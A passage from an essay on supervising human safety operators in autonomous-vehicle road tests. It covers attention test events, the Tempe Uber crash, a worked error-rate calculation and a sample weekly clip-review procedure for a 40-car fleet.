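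No developer appears to have published results from tests like these, so their value has to be inferred from baggage screening and training practice. A light on the windscreen may be easier or harder to notice than a pedestrian in dark clothing, so test results are most useful for comparisons, such as between day and night shifts. Frequent tests may also make operators more watchful, which is welcome, but the results would then overstate how well operators perform without tests.

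### Whether anyone can do the job

A critic could accept all of this and still object that it preserves a job nobody can do well. Neither training nor less reliable automation solves the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people noticed more failures when a system failed more often, but still noticed fewer than people who did the task by hand. If lapses are inevitable, a company that films its operators is mostly collecting evidence against them. In Tempe, the cabin camera recorded Vasquez, the only person charged, but not the managers who weren't watching.

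The objection is right about attention. Coaching can stop an operator from using a phone, but nothing described here will keep a person fully alert through hours in which nothing happens. Review is still useful because it can also measure how far the company can rely on the operator as a safeguard. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the safety case for a road test must account for how well operators perform in practice, given the failures they are likely to face.

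Suppose the 40 cars average 25 mph, so they cover 40,000 miles a week, and the software makes a dangerous error every 5,000 miles, or eight times a week. If the company assumes operators catch 99 percent of these errors, it expects one to go uncorrected about every 12 weeks. If test events suggest they catch 90 percent, and real errors are no easier to notice, one goes uncorrected about every nine days. At that rate, the company should probably not be on public roads.

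The company could then lower the speed, return to a closed course, or make the car less dependent on the operator. Uber eventually made its car less dependent on the operator. It told the NTSB that in a simulation of the Tempe crash, its software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. An operator would not have needed to look up, but the result doesn't prove that the software was safe in general, because engineers can tune software to pass a case they already know. Google went further because of its 2012 footage and stopped designing cars that relied on a driver's attention.

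This reply works only if the company is prepared to stop the cars because of what it measures. If it records operators' lapses and disciplines them but keeps driving, it has done what the critic accuses it of. It should write down in advance the detection rate at which it would halt testing, and log its managers' decisions alongside the operators' mistakes. It should also resist relaxing the limit as the software improves, since Koopman and Osyk point out that supervision gets harder as failures become rarer.

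### A sample week for a fleet of 40 cars

The following illustrative procedure uses the same hypothetical fleet, with five line managers, and the strict software setting from the last row of the table. The safety department employs one full-time reviewer and a part-time second reviewer.

1. **Every morning,** the system gives the reviewer about 200 one-minute clips in random order, with the road and cabin side by side. Over the week these comprise 575 flagged clips, 400 random ones and 20 old clips with known lapses. The reviewer can't tell which are which.
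2. **By the end of the day,** the reviewer has logged a verdict on each clip. At a minute and a half per clip this takes five hours, split into short sessions. If a clip shows a phone in use or a driver asleep, the reviewer calls the line manager at once, and the operator does not drive again until they have talked.
3. **The next day,** the second reviewer watches 20 of the same clips without seeing the verdicts. The two discuss any disagreement.
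4. **Within a week of each lapse,** the line manager shows the operator the clip and agrees on a change. Even if every operator needed a ten-minute conversation, each manager would spend less than three hours a week on them.
5. **During the week,** each operator gets two harmless test events at random times.
6. **Two weeks after a conversation,** the reviewer watches five extra clips of that operator to see whether the lapse has recurred. The log keeps these apart from the random sample.
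7. **On Friday,** the head of safety receives one page with the number of clips due and watched, the lapse rate in the random sample, the share of known lapses the reviewer found, the share of test events operators noticed, and any overdue conversations.
8. **On Monday,** the cars stay in the garage if the reviewer watched less than 90 percent of the clips due, or if operators' detection rate over the past four weeks fell below the company's written limit.

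The two reviewers together spend about 27 hours a week on routine review, less than 2 percent of the time the cars spend on the road. The last step matters most because it gives managers who want high mileage a reason to protect the reviewers' time.
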